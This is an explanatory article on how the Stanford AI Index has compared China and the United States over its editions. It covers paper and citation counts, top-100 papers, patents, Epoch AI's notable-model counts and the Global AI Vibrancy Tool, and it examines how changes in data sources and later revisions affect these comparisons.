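# How the Stanford AI Index has measured the US-China gap in AI research and models

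## The AI Index and what it has said about the United States and China

The AI Index is an annual report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It covers research papers, AI models, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion, with many of the figures broken down by country. Nine editions have come out since 2017, the latest in April 2026. By its counts, China has published more papers for most of that period, while American organisations have produced more of the models that specialists consider important. In 2025 HAI added that the best Chinese models now performed almost as well as the best American ones.

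### Who produces the Index, and from what

The Index began as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), a long-term Stanford project that the AI researcher Eric Horvitz and Mary Horvitz endowed in the mid-2010s. AI100 published its first review of the field in 2016. Its faculty director, Russ Altman, wanted "a more continuous set of collected metrics" alongside such reviews, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who thought people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data, conceived the Index and recruited its first steering committee: Raymond Perrault of SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Jack Clark of OpenAI. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao paid for the first edition.

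Perrault and Yolanda Gil now co-chair a committee of 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Most members hold university posts. Others work at companies, including Anthropic and Google, whose models the Index compares with Chinese ones. No member has a listed affiliation in China. This probably affects the choice of headline figures more than the figures themselves, because HAI gets most of its data from other organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, supplies data on models, the analytics firm Quid supplies investment figures, and LinkedIn and the labour-market firm Lightcast supply data on hiring and job advertisements.

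The AI Index has changed which databases it uses to count papers. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) used Scopus, Elsevier's database of peer-reviewed literature. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) added Microsoft Academic Graph, which covers more publications. A country's total can therefore jump between editions even if its research output has not changed.

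HAI writes the AI Index for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists in its introduction citations in *The New York Times*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and hundreds of academic papers, as well as briefings for companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo. In 2020 HAI surveyed more than 140 readers, who wanted to use the Index to compare countries, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). HAI responded by collecting more national data, especially on economics and publications.

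In recent editions of the AI Index, an *AI publication* is a paper, preprint, book or thesis that an automatic classifier has labelled as being about AI. A country's *citation share* is the percentage of all citations to AI publications that go to that country's publications. The *top-100 papers*, which HAI has reported since the 2025 edition, are the 100 most-cited AI publications of a given year. A *notable model* is one that Epoch AI has selected for its database as state of the art, historically significant or highly cited.

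HAI measures the quality of models with *benchmarks*, which are standard tests, and the *Arena score*, a chess-style rating computed from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. (Arena has also been called Chatbot Arena, LMSYS and LMArena.) The *performance gap* is the difference in score between the best US model and the best Chinese model on the same test.

The year on the cover is the year of publication, but the *data year*, the year that a figure describes, is usually one or two years earlier. The best-known numbers of the 2024 edition, 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China, count models released in 2023, which HAI reported in April 2024. The lag also varies within an edition. In 2026 HAI reported Arena scores from March 2026 alongside model counts for 2025 and top-100 papers for 2024, so saying that China leads on some of these measures and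 the United States on others combines data up to two years apart in a fast-changing field.

### The headline statements

The first edition contained little about China. It tracked the growth of AI as a field, and Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes its "AI Vibrancy Index" as combining academic and industrial trends to gauge the liveliness of AI in general. The job figures came from the recruitment sites Indeed and Monster, and one of the main statistics was enrolment in a machine-learning course at Stanford. Shoham acknowledged at the launch that the report was very US-centric. The following year, Shoham and colleagues called it "heavily skewed towards North American activities", which they attributed to a shortage of partners abroad rather than any intrinsic bias. Their own edition added country-level detail to many of the measures and began the index's comparison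 of China with the United States.

| Edition | Author | Statement about the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stanford HAI | Measures AI as a field, largely with American data; no headline comparison |
| 2018 | Shoham and colleagues | Europe is "the largest publisher of AI papers", followed by China and then the US; US authors have the highest citation impact |
| 2019 | Perrault and colleagues | China publishes as many papers as Europe, "having passed the US in 2006"; US papers still have more citation impact |
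| 2021 | Stanford HAI | "China overtakes the US in AI journal citations", but not in conference papers |
| 2022 | Stanford HAI | China leads in total publications; the US leads in citations to conference papers and preprints |
| 2023 | Stanford HAI | China leads in total publications; US citation leads are "slowly eroding" |
| 2024 | Stanford HAI | The US is the main source of top models; in HAI's summary, "the U.S. overshadows" |
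| 2025 | Stanford HAI | China leads in publication totals, the US in "highly influential research"; Chinese models approach parity in performance |
| 2026 | Stanford HAI | "China leads in research, while the U.S. leads in notable model development"; the performance gap "has effectively closed" |

HAI published no edition in 2020: the third came out in December 2019 and the fourth in March 2021.

The right-hand column reflects both a race and changes in what was being compared. HAI had already been following journal citations when China passed the United States on that measure. But Europe was a full contender in 2018 and 2019, and Perrault and colleagues hoped that their data would dispel the impression that "AI development is largely a tussle between the US and China". The next edition included a contest between those two countries among its nine top takeaways.

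The 2021 edition describes the American lead in conference papers in two ways. In the list of takeaways, Stanford HAI credited the United States with "consistently (and significantly) more" conference papers than China, and added that these papers also drew more citations. In the chapter highlights a few pages later, the lead was in "more cited" conference papers, a narrower claim that could be true even if China published more conference papers. The dates when China passed the United States also differ between editions. In the 2019 edition, China passed the United States in 2006, for journal and conference papers together. In the 2021 edition, China moved ahead briefly in 2004 and then again in 2017, for journal papers alone. These dates may both be correct, since the two editions counted different sets of papers.

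Between 2023 and 2024, the AI Index's emphasis moved from papers to models. The earlier headlines were about a slowly shrinking American lead in citations, while the later ones were about an overwhelming American lead in notable models, so the change need not mean that the United States had regained ground. HAI had also reported American dominance in large models in 2023, but less prominently.

The difference between the 2025 and 2026 editions is subtler. In 2025, HAI said China led in the quantity of research and the United States in its influence. The 2026 headline says China "leads in research" without qualification. The sentence beneath it lists publication volume, citations and patent grants, and says the United States still has the "higher-impact patents". The stronger wording has a real basis, because citations measure influence to some extent and China's share of the top-100 papers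 had grown. Still, the headline claims more than the list supports, and people are more likely to repeat the headline.

Stanford HAI applied the phrase "effectively closed" only to the gap between the scores of the two countries' best models. In the same edition, US private investment in AI is more than 23 times China's, though this ratio probably overstates the difference because it leaves out Chinese government funds. The United States also has over ten times as many data centres as any other country. Fortune (2026) opened its coverage by saying that China had "taken a bite out of the U.S.'s lead in artificial intelligence", and cited model performance, patents, publications and robots together as evidence. That reading is understandable, since HAI's takeaway puts most of those items in one paragraph, but China had already led in publications for years.

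### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

HAI merges its measures into a single ranking in one place, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. This interactive website scores countries on "vibrancy", meaning the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. Perrault and colleagues launched it in 2019 with 34 indicators and a warning that single rankings of countries are "notoriously tricky". They let users set the parameters and find their own perspective. By 2024, the tool had default weights and an official ranking, which HAI announced under the title "Global AI Power Rankings".

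*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the tool that covers 36 countries and 42 indicators. The indicators are grouped into eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The research and development pillar includes papers, citations, patents and notable models. The economy pillar includes private investment and hiring, and the infrastructure pillar includes supercomputers and internet speed.

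The calculation has three steps. Since papers and dollars have no common unit, the tool first rescales every indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{country's value} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

Suppose an indicator counts notable models, the United States has 61, China has 15 and the lowest country has none. The United States scores 100 and China about 25. The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicator scores within each pillar, and finally a weighted average of the pillar scores:

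$$V_k = \frac{\sum_j W_j\, p_{jk}}{\sum_j W_j}$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the score of country $k$ on pillar $j$, and $W_j$ is the weight of that pillar, from 0 to 10. For data year 2023 the result was 70.06 for the United States and 40.17 for China.

The scores are relative, so China's score for notable models would fall if it doubled its output while the United States tripled its own. China's 40.17 therefore does not mean that it has 40 per cent of some ideal amount of AI, or 57 per cent of what the United States has.

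Four senior members of the AI Index team set the tool's default weights. Each assigned weights by perceived importance, and the tool uses the median. Fattorini and colleagues report that the four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them lower weights because the international data were patchy. The education pillar counts AI degree programmes taught in English, so a Chinese university gets no credit for teaching AI in Chinese. Where a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of all countries.

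These decisions have little effect on which country ranks first. The final score is an average, so a country that leads on every pillar wins under any pillar weights, and Fattorini and colleagues found the United States dominant on nearly all of them. China can still come first if a user sets every weight to zero except those for the research pillar and, within it, journal publications. China then scores 100 because it led the world on that indicator in 2023, but this setting ignores most of the tool's indicators. The size of the American lead depends much more on the weights. Moving weight towards publications narrows it, while moving weight towards private investment or notable models widens it. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights affects the index, and sliders on the site let users try their own. Users can also switch to per-capita figures, which lifts small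 countries such as Singapore.

The latest release dates from November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. The United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, with India third at 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US*. HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

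Taken at face value, the scores show the gap between the two leaders growing from about 30 points to about 42 in a single year, the same data year in which HAI saw Chinese models approach parity with American ones. This is partly because the vibrancy score counts money, papers and policy but has no indicator for how well a country's best model performs. The change of indicators may also account for some or all of the increase, and shifts lower in the ranking suggest that it did affect the results. When HAI first published the 2023 ranking, the United Kingdom was third and India fourth, as Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) reported. A year later, Outlook Business gave their 2023 positions as sixth and seventh. The United States and China are far enough ahead to keep their places through such revisions, whereas India, South Korea and the United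 Kingdom are within about five points of each other.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, works with Peking University on an index built on the same principle as Stanford's. It scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five groups. 刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, that the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49 for data year 2025. These scores cannot be compared with Stanford's because each index has its own scale. Both indexes rank the United States first and China second, but they differ on how the gap changed. Between data years 2023 and 2024, the gap in the published Stanford scores widened, while the American lead in the Chinese index shrank from 22.02 points to 19.96. By 2025 that lead had fallen to 17.95.

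## Counting research papers and citations

Most editions of the AI Index since 2018 have compared how many AI papers researchers in China and the United States publish, and how often those papers are cited. HAI takes records from a bibliographic database, uses software to pick out those about AI, and counts them by country. The totals depend heavily on the details of this procedure, several of which have changed.

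### From a paper to a national share

Stanford HAI introduced the current procedure in 2025. It starts with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, and keeps those in English that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. HAI acknowledges that this leaves out papers by social scientists and others who use AI methods in their own fields.

A program called the CSO Classifier then identifies which of these publications are about AI. It compares each title and abstract with a list of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of which belong to AI. One part finds direct mentions of a topic. Another finds related phrases using word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The last part removes stray matches and adds the broader topics that the remaining ones belong to.

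The next step is to assign each paper to a country. OpenAlex records where each author's institution is, and if the paper does not state an institution, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's recent publications. The author's nationality doesn't matter, so a paper by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total. Papers for which OpenAlex has no country go into an "unknown" category.

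Each country then gets one credit per paper, however many of the authors work there. In HAI's example, a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. Finally, HAI adds up each country's credits and the citations to its papers, and converts both totals to percentages.

The percentages for all areas add up to 100, even though many papers count more than once. HAI therefore seems to divide each area's credits by the total number of credits rather than the number of papers. If so, China's 23.2 per cent for 2023 is its share of all credits, and the share of papers with at least one author in China was somewhat higher.

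Some researchers split each paper between countries instead. Hung (2025) did this with OpenAlex data and found that the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 per cent in 2000 to less than 25 per cent in 2025, while China's rose sharply. China's rise therefore does not depend on HAI's crediting rule. *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, sets out several rules for crediting papers to countries. It also warns that different collections of papers can give different results, which is a larger problem for the AI Index than the choice of crediting rule.

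### Why the editions do not form one series

HAI has used four main suppliers of publication data since 2018 (Elsevier, Microsoft, CSET and OpenAlex), and the method has changed even when the supplier stayed the same.

| Edition | Source of papers | Languages | How AI papers are identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Scopus | Mainly English | Elsevier's classifier, built on about 800 search terms |
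| 2019, 2021 | Scopus and Microsoft Academic Graph; arXiv for preprints | Mainly English in Scopus, several in Microsoft's database | Elsevier's classifier; Microsoft's own subject labels; arXiv categories |
| 2022 | CSET's merged collection | English | CSET's classifier, trained on arXiv subject tags |
| 2023 | CSET's merged collection, including the Chinese database CNKI | English and Chinese | The same classifier for English; keywords for Chinese |
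| 2024 | CSET's merged collection, without CNKI | English | A new CSET classifier |
| 2025, 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only | English | CSO Classifier |

Definitions of AI have varied considerably. Under Microsoft's subject labels, only a quarter of the papers at AAAI 2020, a major AI conference, counted as AI publications. The 2021 edition also split credit for journal and conference papers between countries, so if a paper had authors in three countries, each received a third of a credit.

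The largest break in the publication counts came between the 2023 and 2024 editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave a world total of 496,010 publications for 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 242,290 for 2022 and called this an increase of 1.1 per cent, which implies about 239,700 for 2021, less than half the figure in the previous edition. In a footnote, HAI mentions the new sources and method but says only that the numbers "differ slightly".

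The 2024 edition is also inconsistent about which languages its publication figures cover. The chapter says they include English- and Chinese-language publications, but the appendix says CSET analysed only the English-language part of its collection. CSET had also dropped the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major source of Chinese-language research. The appendix is probably right, since it describes the method in detail and the chapter's sentence closely resembles one from the previous year's edition.

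The loss of Chinese-language papers cannot explain the whole drop. Between the two editions, the count of journal papers for 2021 fell by about a quarter, but the count of conference papers fell by almost two-thirds, from 85,094 to 31,629. Preprints, which authors post online before peer review, fell from about 65,000 in 2021 to about 5,000 in 2022. American researchers had been relatively strong in conference papers and preprints, so the new method could have changed the comparison between countries as well as the total. The 2024 edition doesn't let readers check this, because its research chapter gave no country shares for publications. It highlighted China's dominance in patents instead.

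The move to OpenAlex in 2025 caused another break in the series, which is easier to miss. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted about 242,700 publications for 2023 and reported growth of 19.7 per cent, which implies about 202,800 for 2022. The previous edition's figure for 2022 was almost the same as the new figure for 2023, so joining the two would wrongly suggest that AI research had stopped growing.

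Outside the AI Index, the totals vary even more. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) puts the world total for 2024 at 60,000, less than a quarter of HAI's 258,000. Digital Science owns Dimensions, one of the databases CSET dropped along with CNKI. Despite the lower total, Digital Science also found China ahead in publications and citations.

English-only counts probably understate China's output. CSET originally chose to include CNKI, and its *Counting AI Research* explains that counts with and without the database may differ. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's current figures, notes that they cover only papers with an English title or abstract and that many Chinese journals are missing from the sources. Chinese-language papers belong in a measure of how much AI research China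 does, but they may be less relevant to how much it contributes to the literature that researchers elsewhere read.

### The two countries' shares

These are the shares for the last three data years for which HAI published them.

| Data year | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | Journal papers | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| 2021 | Citations to journal papers | 29.1% | 15.1% |
| 2021 | Conference papers | 26.2% | 17.2% |
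| 2021 | Citations to conference papers | 22.0% | 23.9% |
| 2021 | Preprints | 11.9% | 23.5% |
| 2021 | Citations to preprints | 21.0% | 29.2% |
| 2023 | All AI publications | 23.2% | 9.2% |
| 2023 | Citations to all AI publications | 22.6% | 13.0% |
| 2024 | All AI publications | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | Citations to all AI publications | 20.6% | 12.6% |

In 2021 China had four times as many journal papers as the United States, but the United States had twice as many preprints. Preprints matter in AI because researchers often post important work there first, and some of it never appears in a journal. Since 2025 HAI has reported one national share for all publication types combined, so the newer figures no longer show this difference.

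The fall in China's share of publications from 39.8 per cent in 2021 to 23.2 per cent in 2023 comes from a change in the data. The first figure covers journal papers in CSET's English and Chinese data, and the second covers all types of publication in OpenAlex's English-language data.

The fall from 23.2 to 17.8 per cent between 2023 and 2024 looks more serious, because both figures come from OpenAlex and the same kind of classifier. But the share of papers from an unknown country rose from 20.65 to 39.25 per cent over the same year, and every area that HAI lists separately lost ground. Leaving out the unknown papers gives China's share of the rest:

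$$\text{2023: } \frac{23.20}{100 - 20.65} = 29.2\% \qquad \text{2024: } \frac{17.76}{100 - 39.25} = 29.2\%$$

China's share did not change by this measure, and the American share rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.0 per cent, instead of falling from 9.2 to 7.3 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes the jump in unknown papers to a likely change in "metadata coverage", meaning how completely OpenAlex records details such as authors' institutions. Other figures in the edition also point to a change in the records. Among Chinese publications, the share from government institutions rose from 7.0 to 25.1 per cent in one year and the share from universities fell from 84.5 to 54.7 per cent, which is probably too fast to reflect a real reorganisation of Chinese research.

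The calculation assumes that the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the others, which may be wrong. In the 2023 edition, the country was unknown for 23.2 per cent of preprints but only 6.9 per cent of journal papers. If preprints still make up a large part of the unknown papers, the United States may account for more of the unknown papers than its overall share suggests, and 29.2 per cent would be too high for China. But preprints cannot account for all the unknown papers, because there were only about 62,500 preprints in 2024 and there must have been at least 100,000 papers without a country. HAI's 17.8 per cent is best read as a minimum, since it would be China's share only if none of the unknown papers came from China.

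### Citations and home bias

HAI warns that "publication volume is not a measure of research quality". Citations are a closer measure, because they show that other researchers have at least noticed a paper. China's lead is smaller in citations. In 2023 it had about two and a half times the American share of publications, but only 1.7 times the American share of citations. Each credit for an American paper therefore received, on average, roughly one and a half times as many citations as a credit for a Chinese one. The ratio was about the same in 2024.

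Missing country data probably affects citation shares less than publication shares. In 2023, papers from unknown countries made up a fifth of publications but received 7.5 per cent of citations. For 2024, Stanford HAI gives citation shares in the text for the three leading areas but not for unknown countries, so the same correction is not possible. China's citation share fell by two percentage points between 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether this reflects a real loss of influence.

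Researchers tend to cite work from their own country because they know their colleagues' papers, share a language and often work on the same problems. A country that publishes more papers also makes more citations, many of them to its own researchers. Publishing more can therefore raise a country's citation share even if its papers have little influence abroad.

The best available evidence on home bias in AI citations comes from CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*. Highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35 per cent of their citations from outside China, so about 65 per cent came from Chinese sources. That is much more than China's share of the world's AI papers on any of HAI's measures, which is consistent with a home bias. This may be partly because Chinese researchers concentrate on certain topics, such as computer vision and its use in surveillance,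 and cite others who work on them.

American papers did better than Chinese ones in citations from abroad, which CSET links to closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research. But foreign citations to Chinese papers were growing steadily, and a foreign share of 35 per cent is far too large to dismiss China's citations as domestic. CSET's data end in 2019, before much of China's recent growth in AI. HAI's citation shares do not separate domestic from foreign citations, so they cannot show whether the pattern has changed since.

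### The top-100 papers

A country can build a large citation share from many papers with a few citations each, so counting its papers among the year's 100 most cited is a stricter test of influence. HAI takes the 150 most-cited AI publications of the year from OpenAlex, compares them with data from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and cuts the list to 100 after a review. The list for 2023 included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2.

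| Publication year | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The American lead shrank from 31 papers to five in the three years to 2024, mostly because the American count fell by 18. China's count rose by eight, with seven of those papers added in 2024.

CSET's study suggests that the result depends on how selective the measure is. Among the most-cited 5 per cent of AI papers, a much larger group than HAI's 100, China had already drawn level with the United States by 2019. At 13 top AI conferences that year, the United States had 51 per cent of papers and China 31 per cent. The American lead has been largest in the most selective groups of papers, and the latest figures suggest it is now narrowing there too.

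Several features of the count make a lead of five papers less meaningful than it looks:

- **Joint papers.** Each country gets a full credit for a joint paper, so the US and Chinese lists overlap. Collaborations between the two accounted for 24 per cent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019, according to CSET. The ten places that HAI lists had 119 credits between them in 2023 and 155 in 2024. HAI probably chose the ten for their 2024 results, which exaggerates the increase, but more international co-authorship could explain some of China's gain. It cannot explain the American decline.
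- **Hong Kong.** HAI lists Hong Kong separately from China, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of these also have authors in mainland China, so the two figures cannot simply be added. If six or more of the 15 have no mainland author, however, China and Hong Kong together are ahead of the United States.
- **Headquarters.** For these papers, HAI assigns an organisation to the country of its headquarters. Work from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as American.
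- **Citation lag.** Papers from late 2024 had little time to gather citations before the 2026 edition, and the ranking can change as more come in. Such changes have been small so far: HAI lowered the American figure for 2022 from 59 to 58 between editions.

Companies' publishing habits also affect the American total. Papers written only by companies fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024, while companies continued to produce most notable models. Stanford HAI suggests that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or disclose less about their research. This probably lowers the American count more than the Chinese one, because American companies wrote some of the most-cited papers of earlier years. If so, part of the American decline reflects what companies choose to publish rather than the quality of their research.

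### Patents

China's lead in patents is far larger than its lead in papers. China accounted for 74.2 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 per cent. In 2015 the United States had 42.8 per cent and China less than 20 per cent. Stanford HAI credits a patent to the country whose office first granted it, regardless of where the inventors work, so an American company that receives its first grant in China adds to the Chinese total. National standards for granting patents also differ, so HAI advises caution in comparing countries.

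The United States, however, leads China in forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. American patents received 51.9 per cent of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 per cent. About 44 per cent of Chinese AI patents have no forward citations, compared with 19 per cent of American ones.

This comparison favours the United States somewhat, because patents usually take two or three years to receive their first citation. China obtained many of its patents recently, whereas a larger proportion of American patents date from early in the period. Patents also show home bias, since inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. But home bias alone would tend to favour the country with the most patents, so it does not easily explain the American lead. Citations across borders favour China, since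 American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. HAI also notes that researchers have questioned whether forward citations are a good measure of technological impact.

The source of the patent figures also changed. CSET supplied them for the 2024 edition, which reported 62,264 grants worldwide in 2022, 61.1 per cent from China and 20.9 per cent from the United States. For the next edition, HAI switched to its own analysis of PATSTAT, a European Patent Office database, and reported a growth rate that implies about 94,500 grants in 2022. Part of the apparent growth from 62,264 grants in 2022 to 131,121 in 2024 therefore comes from the change of source. China was far ahead in both editions.

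## Counting notable models

Companies now write few of the most-cited papers, but they produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, so a count of models includes work that a count of papers leaves out. The United States has led China on this measure in every edition since 2023, most recently by 50 models to 30. The size of the lead depends partly on how Epoch AI selects the models and when HAI copies the list.

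### How a model enters the count

Epoch AI keeps a database of machine-learning models and marks some of them as notable. A model can enter the database only if there is reliable documentation of it, it has a component that learns, and someone has actually trained it. It is notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- The computing for its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
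- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually as measured on a recognised benchmark.
- It had a similar level of historical significance.

Epoch's staff can also add a model they judge equally notable, for example because it is unusually good for its price. When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch normally prefers the version that used the most computing power, and adds others if they are notable themselves.

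Some of these criteria may be harder for Chinese models to meet. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Malik's independent analysis of Epoch's data, *70 Years of AI*, found a peak training cost of $388 million, which would put the threshold at about $3.9 million. A cheaper model must meet another criterion. A model that matches the world's best a few months later does not count as state of the art.

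Epoch AI has made a special effort to find Chinese models, but says its coverage of them "may still be worse" because its staff find it harder to search Chinese-language documents and websites. It expects few gaps among the models that used the most computing power. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

As with papers, HAI counts a joint model once for each country where an author's institution is based. For 2023, the ten countries in HAI's chart had a total of 109 models, but the figures by sector add up to only 89, so at least 20 of the 109 were repeat counts.

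The 2023 edition assigned each institution to the country of its headquarters. Later editions say "based in" instead, but a parent company's location still seems to affect the count. Google's total of 12 notable models in 2025 includes the work of DeepMind, its London-based laboratory. The United Kingdom had one notable model that year, so at least 11 of Google's 12 did not count as British.

### The published counts

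HAI introduced the measure in the 2023 edition as "significant machine learning systems". Epoch renamed its "inclusion criteria" as "notability criteria" in October of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. In 2024 HAI began using the term "notable machine learning models" and distinguishing a system, such as ChatGPT, from the model inside it, such as GPT-4. HAI used Epoch's database as its source throughout.

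These are the figures as HAI first published them:

| Data year | Edition | United States | China | All countries | US models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 2023 | 16 | 3 | 38 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 61 | 15 | 89 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 40 | 15 | 61 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 50 | 30 | 95 | 1.7 |

The last column seems to show China catching up steadily, but the four rows come from four different versions of Epoch's database.

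The 2024 edition also contained a separate count of *foundation models*, which are very large models that can be used for many tasks. The data came from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project that tracks such models. Of the 149 released in 2023, Stanford HAI attributed 109 to the United States and 20 to China. The totals since 2019 were 182 and 30. According to a footnote, Ecosystem Graphs may underreport models from China and South Korea. The research chapters of the next two editions omitted this count.

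### How past counts have changed

Epoch keeps adding models from earlier years, and HAI warns in each edition that its yearly totals might not match those in the previous one. The differences are large:

| Data year | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 38 | | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | | | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | | | 95 |

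According to the first published figures, the number of notable models more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, from 38 to 89. The 2026 edition puts the increase over the same period at 31 per cent, from 91 to 119.

Much of the change comes from models discovered late. In the autumn of 2023, Epoch checked its database for models it should have marked as notable, and planned to add 1,000 more systems. A model can also become notable years after its release, once enough researchers have cited it.

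The criteria have changed as well. Epoch's older guide required only 1,000 citations and did not mention training cost. The higher citation threshold would remove some older models, and the totals for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The largest drop was for 2018, from 51 to 37. It is unclear when Epoch raised the threshold, because its changelog does not record the change and its main data page still gives the old figure.

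Epoch adds some models to its records late, so the count for the most recent year in any edition is probably too low. In 2025, Stanford HAI reported that all major geographic areas had released fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, and suggested that larger training runs and more complex technology might be responsible. The total fell by 42 per cent in that edition's data but by only 18 per cent in the next edition's data for the same two years, so much of the reported fall was due to the delay in Epoch's records.

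In 2026, Stanford HAI reported another decline, from 98 models to 95. This decline may well disappear as more models are added to the database, which HAI copied on 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the end of the year it was counting. Four more models would turn the decline into an increase. The 2023 total grew by 16 models within a year of its first publication, and the 2024 total by 37.

The revisions also affect the comparison between the two countries. In the first published figures, the American count rose from 40 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, and China's doubled from 15 to 30. Yet the 2026 edition says releases fell in all major areas. The 2025 counts are consistent with that decline only if the revised 2024 counts were at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. HAI gives exact national figures only for 2025, but the revised world total for 2024 is high enough to make this plausible.

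China's 2024 count must therefore have at least doubled after publication. The American count probably grew by a smaller proportion. If China had at least 31 of the 98 models and few were joint, the United States had at most about 67, or two-thirds more than HAI first reported. That would put the American lead at 2.2 to one at most, compared with 2.7 to one in the original figures.

The world total fell by only three models between 2024 and 2025, so the revised 2024 figures were probably close to 51 for the United States and 31 for China, unless gains in smaller countries offset larger declines in these two. That would give a US-to-China ratio of 1.6 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. If so, China's apparent gain between those years comes almost entirely from comparing an early count with a later one, and China was already closer to the United States in 2024 than the original figures suggested.

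Rankings of smaller producers are even less certain. In 2024 HAI reported that the European Union and the United Kingdom together had overtaken China for the first time since 2019, with 25 notable models in 2023 against China's 15. Later editions added 30 models to the 2023 total, three times that 10-model gap.

### What the count measures

Each notable model adds one to a country's total, whether it is the most capable model in the world or the best at a narrow task. A company therefore adds more to the total by releasing several notable specialised models than by putting the same effort into a single general model.

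In 2025 OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and DeepSeek four. OpenAI accounted for 38 per cent of the American total and Alibaba for 37 per cent of the Chinese total, so a change in either company's release schedule could noticeably alter the comparison between the countries, even if the quality of their best models stayed the same.

The count also depends on which models Epoch identifies. The 2025 edition listed no notable models from 2024 made by universities alone. HAI cautioned that universities may still have produced some that Epoch had not identified, and that academic work often takes longer to gain recognition. Epoch could likewise miss models from Chinese laboratories that are little known abroad.

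HAI responds that the database is "not a census of all AI models" and that readers should use it to identify patterns. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, HAI says the database can reveal trends "in relative terms" even though some models may be missing. HAI also acknowledges that Epoch may overlook countries that receive less coverage, and asks readers to report missing models.

This is a reasonable defence of some uses of the data. An incomplete list can still show the correct ratio between two countries if it misses the same proportion of each country's models, and the correct trend if that proportion also stays constant over time. The 2024 revisions suggest that neither condition holds, since Epoch initially missed a larger proportion of China's notable models and the undercount was much worse for the latest year. The finding that the United States leads is more secure because no revision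 so far has changed it.

### Other ways of counting

The United States also comes first in other counts of models, though the size of its lead varies enormously.

Stanford HAI counted authors as well as systems in the 2023 edition. The significant systems of 2022 had 285 authors at American institutions, 139 at British ones and 49 at Chinese ones. The American lead over China was 5.8 to one for authors, close to the 5.3 to one for systems. Counting authors gives more weight to models with large teams, though these models are not necessarily more important.

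Epoch AI's wider database now lists 3,731 models, of which only 1,128 meet a notability criterion. Epoch used this wider set to study Chinese models because they have historically been less likely to qualify as notable. In January 2025, 485 of the 2,233 models it examined, or 22 per cent, had at least one developer headquartered in China.

Malik found that the American share of all models in the database fell from roughly 60 per cent in 2018 to 38 per cent in 2024, with the United States still first and China second. In HAI's revised data, the United States had at least 51 of the 98 notable models of 2024, or 52 per cent. The American share is higher among notable models than among all models, though the two figures are not exactly comparable because Malik assigned each model to a single country. The difference is probably partly because American models are more important on average and partly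 because Epoch is better at recognising important American ones.

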